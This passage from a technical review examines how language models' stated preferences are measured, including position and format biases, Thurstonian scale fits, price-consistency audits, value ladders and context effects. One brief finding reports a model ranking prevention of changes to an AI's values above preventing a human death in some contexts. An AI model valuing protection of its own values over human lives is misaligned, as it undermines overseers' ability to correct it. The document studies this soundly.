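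A second test is to improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and a car, an extra $100 should make it choose the money in both orders, and a slightly better car should make it choose the car in both. If a habit of answering A is instead overriding a preference, at least one of these changes should leave it answering A in both orders. That result would still be ambiguous, because money and cars might be too different for the model to rank precisely, in which case small improvements wouldn't matter. Mazeika and colleagues both raised and lowered the sum, but by a factor of about three each time, and for only one pair. Nobody appears to have tested small improvements on a large set of preferences.

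Comparing the size of the push on close and clear pairs would also help. It should vanish once the model has a clear preference if the indifference hypothesis is right, but stay the same in log-odds if the rival account is right. Even a constant push would barely show in the choices on clear pairs. In the last row of the table, a push of 3 in either direction moves the model only between 95% and 100%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position bias mainly affects choices between options of similar utility, which both accounts predict. It also measures the bias on the scale of utility and describes it as "state-dependent". That fits poorly with a constant push, but a bias can vary from pair to pair for reasons other than indifference.

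Won and colleagues instead changed how they accessed the models. Their first results for Opus came through a subscription command-line client. They then repeated the dilemmas through the provider's programming interface (API), and again with reasoning switched on.

| | Client | API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus: share of dilemmas locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus: distance from 50:50 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
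| DeepSeek: share of dilemmas locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek: distance from 50:50 | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

For Opus, the change of client accounts for the whole rise in the second row, since reasoning was off both before and after it. Turning reasoning on then reduced the lock further without making the choices more one-sided. Dilemmas that had produced apparent neutrality now produced firm choices. Settled indifference should not disappear when the user switches clients, so the locked answers are poor evidence of what these two models value. Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers given with reasoning show the models' true values either, and a model could form a preference while it reasons.

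### Content and order

A score with a size, unlike a bare letter, can show directly whether a preference lies underneath a lock. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, studied a small network that reads the internal states of a language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, as it processes two replies to the same request. The network tries to pick the reply that a person preferred. Its score s is positive if it picks the first reply and negative if it picks the second. For a chosen reply c and a rejected reply r, Kirin splits the score into two parts:

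content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

If the preference is 1 and the bias is 3, the two scores are 1 + 3 = 4 and −1 + 3 = 2. The content part is then 1 and the order part is 3.

Kirin first tested the network with the preferred reply always in first place and reported 95.2% accuracy. In a rerun on 8,552 pairs, the network was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. It picked the first reply in both orders on 75.8% of the pairs. The content part alone identified the preferred reply 64.7% of the time.

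An earlier check had missed the problem. Kirin had swapped the options in 100 pairs and found that the two scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. That shows the network responds to content, but adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation.

These figures also make it possible to test whether the network was indifferent between the two replies when position decided its answer. The network was right in both orders on about 19% of pairs (94.9 minus 75.8). The content part is right on all of those, which leaves nearly 46 points of its 64.7% accuracy that must come from the 76% of pairs on which position decided the answer. The content part was therefore right on about 60% of those pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the network had been indifferent.

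The bias also changed during training, while the preferences hardly did. The average order part was 0.53 after the first pass through the training data, 1.26 after the second and close to zero after the fourth. Accuracy based on the content part stayed between 63.7% and 65.3% over all five passes. Kirin trained this small network for one task, so we can't use it to determine what GPT-4o's letters mean. But it shows that a system can look locked on most pairs and still have a weak preference on many of them.

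### Averaging or estimating the bias

Suppose the model's unbiased preference has log-odds d, and position bias adds b in one order and subtracts b in the other. Averaging the log-odds across the two orders then recovers d exactly, but averaging the probabilities doesn't recover the unbiased probability. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that, under this assumption, the averaged probability is always on the correct side of 50% but closer to 50% than the unbiased probability.

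The weaker signal requires more calls. With d at 1 and no bias, it takes about 15 calls to put the average two standard errors above 50%. With a bias of 3, it takes about 96, split evenly between the two orders.

The shrinkage is also uneven, which can make a coherent judge look incoherent. Suppose a judge prefers essay X to Y by 1 and Y to Z by 1, and so X to Z by 2. With a bias of 3, the averages over both orders are 55%, 55% and 63%. But on a single scale of scores, two steps of 55% add up to only 60%. Averaging has created a gap of 3 percentage points that isn't in the judge's preferences. Cai and colleagues prove that such a gap almost always arises when a judge has an order bias, though they note that it can be small.

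A user can't simply average log-odds pair by pair, since a model that answers A in 20 calls out of 20 has an estimated log-odds of infinity. Cai and colleagues instead fit all of a judge's comparisons together, with one score for each item and one order bias for the judge. This doesn't even require every pair to appear in both orders. Suppose the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The three log-odds add up to

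(X − Y + b) + (Y − Z + b) + (Z − X + b) = 3b

The scores cancel, so any total other than zero reveals the bias, although no pair has appeared twice.

To test the method, they collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 model judges, in both orders, on three sets of comparisons that people had also judged. For five order-sensitive judges, they then kept nearly all the comparisons in one order and swapped only 5%. A fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human choices, while their method remained stable. Estimating the bias is therefore useful when the orders are unbalanced. A user who can run both orders for every pair gains less, mainly a better estimate of how strong each preference is.

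Subtracting a constant assumes that a judge's bias is the same on every pair. If the bias appears only when the judge is indifferent, the subtraction will distort its clear preferences. Averaging over both orders doesn't require this assumption to give a 50:50 result for a judge that chooses only by letter. Neither method makes the judge agree with people. Cai and colleagues treat that as a separate problem that requires human judgments.

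### A second order in the same prompt

Swapping works for two options, but many judges score a single text by choosing from a list of scores, each with a description. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026) treated this as a multiple-choice question and tested six open-weight models. For a five-point scale, they put the list in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice across the ten. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. The table shows the results for three judges on a set of news summaries.

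| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The bias differs between judges in direction as well as size, so no single correction will suit them all. Changing the temperature made no difference. An instruction to ignore the order left the bias at 99% of its original strength, and two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On one set of stories, GPT-OSS-20B's bias fell sharply between low and medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort. The fall in position lock that Won and colleagues saw with reasoning may therefore not carry over to other models and tasks.

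Because averaging ten orders takes ten calls, some of its benefit could come from the extra calls alone. Xu and colleagues tested this by repeating one order ten times. Averaging ten different orders improved agreement with human scores, and the repeats achieved only 8% of that improvement, while three different orders achieved 70%. The judges ran at temperature zero, so the repeats were nearly identical and averaging them could remove little noise. Randomly chosen orders did about as well as balanced ones. In 8 of 12 comparisons, averaging balanced orders gave detectably better agreement with human scores than repeating one order, mostly for the more biased judges.

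Balancing the list of scores doesn't protect against other order effects. When a model scores several criteria at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, the prompt also lists those criteria in some order. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and tested whether each one's score depended on its position in the prompt. It did in 58 of 60 tests, while chance alone would produce about three such results. In the largest case, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.80 on a five-point scale.

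The experiments tested the order of the scores and the order of the criteria in separate prompts, and the prompts with several criteria did not list the scores, so the results don't show how the two effects combine. But an evaluator who balances only the order of the scores has no reason to expect the order of the criteria to stop mattering. By the held-out standard, balancing one order masks the judge's sensitivity to order, because rearranging another part of the prompt reveals it again.

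These effects can change which text wins even when they hardly change the judge's overall agreement with people. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate texts for each prompt, once with the score options in the usual order and once using the judge's scores averaged over ten orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. It changed on 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no average preference for any position. Some of these changes may be ties that the two methods broke differently, since a judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often gives two of the four candidates the same score.

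## Audits of whether averaged preferences fit one scale of value

A model's choices may not fit a single scale of value, even after an experimenter averages them over both orders of the options. On such a scale, the distance between two options predicts how often the model chooses one over the other. Mazeika and colleagues report that the choices of large models come close to fitting one, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. Later audits used other kinds of questions and found disagreements that averaging doesn't remove.

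### Fitting a scale to choices

The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, with a mean value μ and a spread σ for each option, is called a Thurstonian model. It assumes that for every choice, the chooser draws a new value for each of the two options and takes the higher one. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If a parrot has a mean of 1, a bicycle has a mean of 0 and both have a spread of 0.7, the parrot is chosen about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best match the observed choices.

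Mazeika and colleagues fitted a single scale of value to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. For the largest models, the estimate was less than 1%.

### What a good fit can hide

A Thurstonian model has no term for stable contradictions, so it can only represent them as random fluctuation. Suppose a language model always chooses a parrot over a bicycle, the bicycle over a watch, and the watch over the parrot. No ranking fits these choices. The best Thurstonian fit gives all three items nearly the same mean, with the bicycle just above the watch, and gives one item, say the parrot, a much wider spread. This fit correctly predicts that the bicycle beats the watch, but it gives the parrot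 a 50% chance in both of its comparisons. The parrot's value appears to fluctuate, although the language model gave the same answers every time.

Full cycles are rare in the largest models, but an accurate fit can also hide mismatches in the strength of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated accuracy from which option the model chose more often in each pair, ignoring how much more often. Suppose a model chooses X over Y in 60% of calls, Y over Z in 60% and X over Z in 55%. The ranking X, Y, Z correctly predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100%. But no Thurstonian model can produce these shares, because X would have to beat Z at least 60% of the time, whatever the spreads. More calls would confirm the mismatch without changing the accuracy.

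Mazeika and colleagues used the same question for the choices they held back as for the choices they fitted. Predicting the held-back choices is a weaker test than asking about the same options in a different way.

### Two ways to ask for a price

Ford and colleagues asked models for amounts of money instead of choices, so they could compare the sizes of the answers as well as their direction. Their audit simulates a system that shops for someone. Each prompt describes a person's preferences, such as a low fare or a short trip, then asks one of two kinds of question.

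An item query asks for the most the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, without showing a price. An offer-pair query shows two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. An answer of +$50 means the second offer is better by $50, and −$50 means it is worse by that amount.

The hypothesis is that one set of dollar values explains the mean answers to all the questions. If item x has the value U(x) and costs p, the offer is worth U(x) − p. The mean answer to the item query should be U(x). For a second item y at price q, the mean answer to the offer-pair query should be

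[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Ford and colleagues let each item have any value, so a failure to fit one scale can't come from a wrong assumption about how much people value space or speed.

This table shows invented mean answers about two hotel rooms, a three-star room that costs $120 and a five-star room that costs $200.

| Question | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| Most the traveller would pay for the three-star room | $150 |
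| Most the traveller would pay for the five-star room | $280 |
| Change in the five-star price that would make the offers equal | −$20 |

According to the first two answers, the three-star room is worth $30 more than it costs and the five-star room $80 more, so the five-star price could rise by $50 before the rooms were equally good value, but according to the third answer it would have to fall by $20. These results differ by $70, and a booking program would choose a different room depending on which question it used. If single answers have a standard deviation of $40 and each mean comes from 15 calls, the standard error of the difference is about $18, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

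The cross-format test compares the two kinds of question in this way. Ford and colleagues also ran a path test, which uses only offer-pair queries. If a model puts the second of three apartments $300 ahead of the first, and the third $200 ahead of the second, it should put the third $500 ahead of the first when asked to compare those two directly.

### Measuring the lack of fit

Ford and colleagues test all the answers together by finding the item values that best fit the mean answers. Their lack-of-fit statistic, T, is the root mean square of the differences between the mean answers and the answers those values imply. In the hotel example, the best-fitting values are about $173 and $257. Each of the three answers is $23 away from what these values imply, so T is $23, even though the two ways of valuing the rooms disagree by $70.

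Some sampling noise remains in T because each mean comes from a limited number of calls. If all Q questions have the same noise, with standard deviation s, and the fit estimates r item values from n calls per question, then on average

T² = mean squared persistent discrepancy + (1 − r/Q) × s²/n

Ford and colleagues use a bootstrap to check whether noise alone could explain T. They create 2,000 sets of artificial answers that match the fitted values on average and vary as much as the model's real answers, then refit the values and recalculate T for each set. If the artificial sets almost never produce a T as large as the real one, the model's answers contain more disagreement than noise can explain.

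The audit used three descriptions of a person's preferences for each of flights, apartments and hotels, giving nine groups of questions. Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. All six models failed the joint test. Even with a strict threshold to account for the nine tests, five models failed in all nine groups and Qwen failed in four. The table shows the average T, in dollars and as a percentage of the offers' prices, and the share of individual tests that detected a gap.

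| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) | Path gaps | Cross-format gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 39% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 40% | 65% |
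| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 55% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 6% | 42% |

Chance alone would produce a gap in about 5% of the individual tests, so Qwen's path results are not unusual. The other path results and all the cross-format results are far above that level. Each model clearly favoured opposite offers under the two kinds of question in 1 to 6 of its 48 cross-format comparisons.

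A larger T can come from noise rather than more persistent inconsistency. Qwen's T for apartments is higher than Claude's, but Qwen passed the test in all three apartment groups and Claude failed in all three. If Qwen's single answers varied by about $370, noise alone would produce a T of $65. More calls would probably reduce Qwen's T, but Claude's T of $38 must include some disagreement that more calls can't remove.

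The high hotel figures also need careful interpretation. The hotel questions cover only three rooms, so the fit can adjust three values to match 23 questions per group. For apartments, it can adjust 21 values to match 39 questions, so it can account for more of the disagreement. The hotel offers also combine ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, which produces odd offers such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night.

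### Do the two questions ask the same thing?

A critic could say that the two price questions mean different things. A model asked for the most a traveller would pay may estimate the going rate for such a room, because few people pay far above it. An offer-pair query shows the model two prices, and it may stay close to them. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that people also state different values depending on how they are asked.

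They reply that they don't assume people would answer both questions alike. The cross-format test checks whether a designer can treat both kinds of answer as measurements of one value, as a system that fits a utility function to them would. This is a reason to run the test, but it doesn't show that the model contradicts itself, because a going rate and a personal limit can differ without inconsistency. The path test is better evidence of inconsistency because it uses the same kind of question throughout, and five of the six models still showed gaps in 39% to 69% of cases.

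The assumption that value falls by one dollar for every dollar of price is harder to defend. It implies that an extra $100 matters as much on a $100 room as on a $900 room. Suppose instead that the burden of a price grows with its square. A traveller would pay up to $300 for room X, which costs $100, and up to $500 for room Y, which costs $200. On the linear assumption, Y's price could rise by $100 before the traveller became indifferent. With the squared burden, the traveller is indifferent when Y costs

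√(500² − 300² + 100²) = $412

Y's price could therefore rise by $212. This traveller is coherent but still has a cross-format gap of $112. A curved burden also creates gaps in the path test.

Some of the hotel misfit may come from such curvature, because the hotel prices differ by a factor of ten. The three flights used as starting points cost $220 to $520, so curvature should have less effect there, yet five models showed cross-format gaps in 72% to 100% of the flight comparisons. Ford and colleagues didn't fit a curved price term, so their results rule out a single linear dollar scale but not all possible single scales of value. They also used one wording for each kind of question, so part of the persistent discrepancy may come from the wording.

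A designer might break difficult comparisons into small steps to avoid making them directly. In a side experiment, Ford and colleagues split four changes, two in apartment size and two in travel time, into 2 to 16 steps. Using 16 steps instead of 2 raised the average gap from 5.7% to 17.1% of the price for Claude, and from 8.3% to 36.2% for GPT-OSS. Each step adds its own sampling noise, so a gap made up entirely of noise could grow by a factor of about 2.4. GPT-OSS's gap grew more than fourfold, but an average over only four changes is weak evidence about long paths in general.

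### Ladders of value

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) returned to forced choices to test whether improving an option makes a model more likely to choose it. They took 100 outcomes from the set Mazeika and colleagues used and turned each into a ladder of seven statements, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder might run from slightly cleaner air in a town to much cleaner air.

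They compared every rung with the same 30 other statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. If a model chooses the town with slightly cleaner air over some other statement, it should also choose the town with much cleaner air over that statement. Each ladder therefore has seven win rates against each statement, one per rung, and the set passes if the rate never falls from one rung to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model has 3,000 sets to test.

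Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When the models chose directly between two statements from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time, but they didn't always follow that ranking when they compared each statement with something else.

The gap between 97% and 59.5% is smaller than it looks, because a curve has six steps and one fall is enough to fail it. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a fall on about 8% of steps would bring the pass rate down to 59.5%. Ajayi and colleagues also used each ladder's rungs to predict choices they had held back, and the rungs clearly helped for 95% of the ladders. These preferences therefore mostly go in the expected direction but don't form a complete order.

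### How much of this is noise?

A rule that fails a model whenever a better rung gets fewer wins than the rung below it can fail a coherent model by chance. Suppose two neighbouring rungs both have a true win rate of 50%, and all the others are certain to win or lose. With 20 independent answers for each rung, the better of the two gets fewer wins 44% of the time. With three neighbouring rungs at 50%, the model fails 76% of the time. Even if the true rates of two neighbouring rungs are 45% and 55%, it fails about 21% of the time.

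The real answers were probably less noisy than this because Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. But temperature zero also exaggerates small shifts. If a slight difference in phrasing gives one rung a 51% chance of winning in either order and the next rung 49%, the win rate falls from about 100% to about zero. Ajayi and colleagues report win rates near 0 or 1 and call the choices decisive, but even a slight preference would produce such rates at temperature zero.

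Order effects could cause more falls in the curve. A rung that wins in only one of the two orders has a win rate of 50%, so if the rung below it wins in both, the curve falls from 100% to 50% and fails.

Differences in phrasing are a concern here because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property, and only 9 of the original 146 ladders passed on all six steps. Ajayi and colleagues dropped the 22 worst and kept the 115 inconclusive ones as candidates, subject to two other checks. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore have a step that may change something besides the intended property.

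They describe two ways to separate noise from genuine falls. The first is to resample the votes and see how often the curve would pass. The second is to count only the falls between rungs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. They report no results from either, so it is unknown how many of the failed curves show persistent inconsistency.

### Does reasoning make preferences more coherent?

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning. They used a statistical test to find which curves had a reliable upward trend.

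| Model | Curves that never fall: no reasoning | With reasoning | Upward trend: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

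Reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 points for the GPT-5.4 models. Nano with reasoning passed more often than the full GPT-5.4 without it, so Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. But the gains were small for Claude and Nemotron, and GLM got worse. Size didn't predict the pass rate within the GPT-5.4 family, since Mini did better than the full model both with and without reasoning. This contradicts a simple reading of the claim that coherence grows with scale, though three related models are a small sample and developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

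Reasoning also made upward trends less common in all six models. A flat curve passes the strict rule, so a model that always rejects every statement on a ladder gets a perfect score. Rejecting them all may be reasonable if the alternative is a cure for a terrible disease, but it doesn't show that the model responds to improvements. Part of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves instead of better-ordered ones. A fairer comparison would use only the curves where the choice changes somewhere on the ladder.

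### When the task around the question changes

In most of these audits, the questions come with no surrounding task, but people often use models for specific writing tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no task. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in different regions, sums of money and changes to the AI itself. They presented every pair of outcomes to each model 20 times per context, 10 times in each order, and fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each context.

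The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Most of that agreement comes from easy comparisons, such as a cured disease against a nuclear war. On average, 61% of the outcomes had a detectably different rank in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did not do so for any region when it had no task or was writing a news article or a Reddit post.

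The distances between outcomes shifted more than their order. The ratio of two fitted values is an exchange rate, such as the number of dollars a model treats as equal to a life. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise accounts for part of this spread, because the highest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the lowest. But noise alone would produce a factor of 2.47 only if each estimate had a typical error of about 40%, which is large for scales based on nearly a thousand votes per outcome.

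To compare the effect of context with that of smaller changes, Trhlik and colleagues ran a separate experiment on how Llama 3.3 70B ranks countries. Context made a detectable difference in 37% of tests, paraphrases in 10% and temperature in 5%, about what chance would produce. They didn't run these controls on the exchange rates, so it is unclear how much a paraphrase would change those rates.

Changing the context also does more than change the wording. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to prefer, and Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. The shifts may therefore not be contradictions, but they still matter when averaging over contexts. Suppose a model always chooses A in school essays and B in the other four contexts. The average is 20% for A, which a Thurstonian fit represents as a preference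 for B with some random fluctuation, so it wrongly predicts B for school essays every time.

### Do fitted values predict how well a model works?

If a fitted scale captures how much a model values each outcome, the model might work harder for outcomes near the top of the scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The study first fitted Thurstonian scales to each model's choices about countries, religions, animal species and policies. The scales predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so by this standard the preferences were highly coherent.

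Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Zhou and Ackerman ran each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of that model's scale and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three model judges compared the two texts without seeing the promises.

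| What the two prompts compared | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-value outcome against low-value outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a high-value outcome made little or no difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. The appeal for effort improved quality in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better texts and the judges could recognise them.

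Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. The experiment supports this for the quality of written work, but a model might do its best on any harmless task, whatever the reward. Also, in three of the four areas, both outcomes saved lives and differed only in whose lives and how many. The last row of the table shows that models can write worse texts when success would fund something harmful, although Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes themselves rather than taking them from each model's scale.

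Fitted scales do better at predicting other choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

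## Experiments that change the wording, the format or the way of asking

Researchers change a prompt's wording to test whether a model's answer depends on something that shouldn't matter. They also change prompts as a remedy, either by averaging answers over several prompts or by switching to one that should give better answers. The same set of prompts can't be used for both the test and the remedy, because averaging combines the set's answers into one and so guarantees agreement within the set.

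*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a board doesn't affect who is winning, so the engine's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.1 on 6.1% of the boards and by more than 0.5 on 0.09%. The engine ran deterministically, so averaging repeated evaluations of the same board would not have reduced these differences.

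If a user evaluates all eight versions of each board and reports the mean, every version gets the same number, because each one leads to the same eight boards. The averaged engine passes the rotation test perfectly, but the test no longer provides evidence of how well the engine judges positions. A held-out check can still provide that evidence. For example, if a position allows only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after that move, but Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.1 in 0.4% of such cases. Giving the engine eight times as much search cut its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

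Fluri and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. GPT-4, for instance, forecast sporting records that got worse in some later years, although a record can only stand or be improved. They note that averaging can make a randomised model more consistent. Experimenters testing such a model therefore need to repeat the original prompt as a control, to measure how much disagreement comes from noise alone.

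### Spaces, capitals and answer formats

A small test on people shows why the control is needed. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave three graduate students true-or-false questions in eight layouts that differed only in spaces and capital letters. In the control, they saw the questions eight times in a single layout. One student was inconsistent on 16% of the questions across the layouts, but on 24% when the layout stayed the same. Without the control, the student's lapses of attention would have looked like sensitivity to layout. The other two students were almost perfectly consistent across layouts.

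The same eight layouts affected all the language models in the study, including GPT-4o. When asked what machines can do that humans cannot, GPT-4o chose "fly", "answering questions" or "perform work", depending on the layout. Across models and tasks, changing one feature of the layout changed about one answer in ten. The most harmful feature in one setting was often the least harmful in another. Larger models were more consistent, but adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't improve consistency. Training a model directly on varied layouts didn't fully solve the problem.

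Kang and colleagues always took the most likely token, so these figures contain little sampling noise but may exaggerate the shift in the underlying probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers with a higher probability tended to be more consistent across layouts, with correlations often between 0.30 and 0.67. Some of the answers therefore probably changed because the options had similar probabilities, and in those cases averaging probabilities over many layouts could settle on one option. Always using the same layout would also produce steady answers but would only mask the disagreement.

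They trace the problem to the model's internal states. A simple classifier could identify the layout from Llama's final layer with over 99% accuracy, which is harmless on its own, since a model may need layout information to process its input. The stronger evidence is that answers agreed less often when two layouts produced more distant internal states, with correlations from −0.31 to −0.64. These correlations are moderate and don't show that the distance causes the disagreement.

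Surveys of values have the same problem. Khan and colleagues asked five models, all since replaced, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. In some prompts, they reversed the list of answers to test for an order effect. In others, they asked the model to reply with the text of an answer instead of its number, to test for a format effect. They scored the four possible answers to each question from 0 to 1 in steps of a third, and averaged three runs at temperature zero for each result.

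The average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys. A researcher could therefore place a model closer to one country or another by choosing the format. Averaging the three runs could barely reduce this effect, because at temperature zero they were nearly identical and all used the same format. Averaging over both directions of the list would cancel a preference for the first answer, but not any difference between replies in numbers and replies in words.

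### Asking for the opposite

A larger change is to reverse the question by asking the model which answers are incorrect instead of which are correct. Each option should appear in exactly one of the two resulting lists, but in Ahn and Yin's example, GPT-4 put C in both lists, and A and B in neither. They call this kind of contradiction prompt-reverse inconsistency.

One pair of replies doesn't show whether the inconsistency is persistent. Suppose a model lists C in 60% of calls that ask which answers are correct and in 40% of calls that ask which are incorrect. The two shares add up to 100%, so its answers are coherent on average. But two single calls, one for each question, will contradict each other 48% of the time, because C appears in both lists in 24% of pairs and in neither in another 24%. A majority vote over many calls to each question removes the contradiction. If the shares are instead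 90% and 70%, the majority votes list C as both correct and incorrect, and more calls make that contradiction more certain.

Reversing a yes-or-no question can also change what "yes" means. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to questions about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. Some questions named one verdict ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), some named its opposite, and others were negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?").

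They use the two opposite questions to separate a judgment from a habit of answering. Let q₁ be the share of replies that call the act wrong when the question names "wrong", and q₂ the share that call it wrong when the question names "right". Then

judgment = (q₁ + q₂) / 2

habit = (q₁ − q₂) / 2

If q₁ is 70% and q₂ is 92%, the judgment is 81% and the habit is −0.11, a preference for answering "no". The average habit across models and languages was also −0.11, so on average the same verdict gets 22 points less support when the model has to say "yes" to express it. Every combination of model and language showed this preference, but its strength varied. More than half of that variation was specific to particular combinations, so one correction for each model or each language would miss much of it.

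Huang and colleagues also had the models choose between letters that stood for full statements, which removes "yes" and "no" from the reply. Two smaller biases remained, one towards the statement containing the word named in the question (0.08 on average) and one towards the statement listed second (0.05). Reversing the order of the statements balances only the bias towards the second statement, so a user needs both opposite wordings as well as both orders.

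Averaging over wordings and orders worked well here. The averaged judgments of the stories had a median correlation of 0.92 with judgments given in free sentences, a format left out of the average, though a correlation can miss changes in individual judgments. When the same model answered in two languages, its judgment of a typical story still differed by 0.10, compared with 0.15 between two different models answering in the same language.

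Negative questions remained a problem because a "yes" to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" can mean that the act was wrong or that it wasn't, and which meaning is usual varies by language. Huang and colleagues classified each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to its opening word and once by reading the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 31.3% of replies to negative questions and 3.3% of replies to plain ones. The whole-sentence readings had a median correlation of 0.94 with the models' free answers. The apparent change in judgment came mainly from the rule for reading "yes", so extra calls would not have corrected it.

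This explanation doesn't apply to prompt-reverse inconsistency when the model replies with a list of options. The model could still misinterpret "incorrect" or process it unreliably, so two conflicting lists don't establish that its underlying assessments of the answer are contradictory.

### Five estimates in one reply

A user can ask a model for five estimates in one call instead of calling it five times. Jhang (2026) tested this on several kinds of judgment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In one example, a model reads about Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and estimates the chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

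The model writes each of these estimates with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not independent samples, and the same is true of repeats within one chat. The example looks like a range around a single guess, and averaging such a range keeps the guess's error.

Jhang compared four prompts on two tasks with known answers, using four models without special reasoning modes. In the first task, the model had to combine a base rate with the result of an imperfect test. In the second, prompts described the same facts either as successes or as failures, and the model had to estimate the chance of success. The table shows the average error and the gap between the answers to the two descriptions, in percentage points.

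| | One direct estimate | Written arithmetic first | Several estimates | Several estimates with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with base rates | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error with successes or failures | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between the descriptions | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

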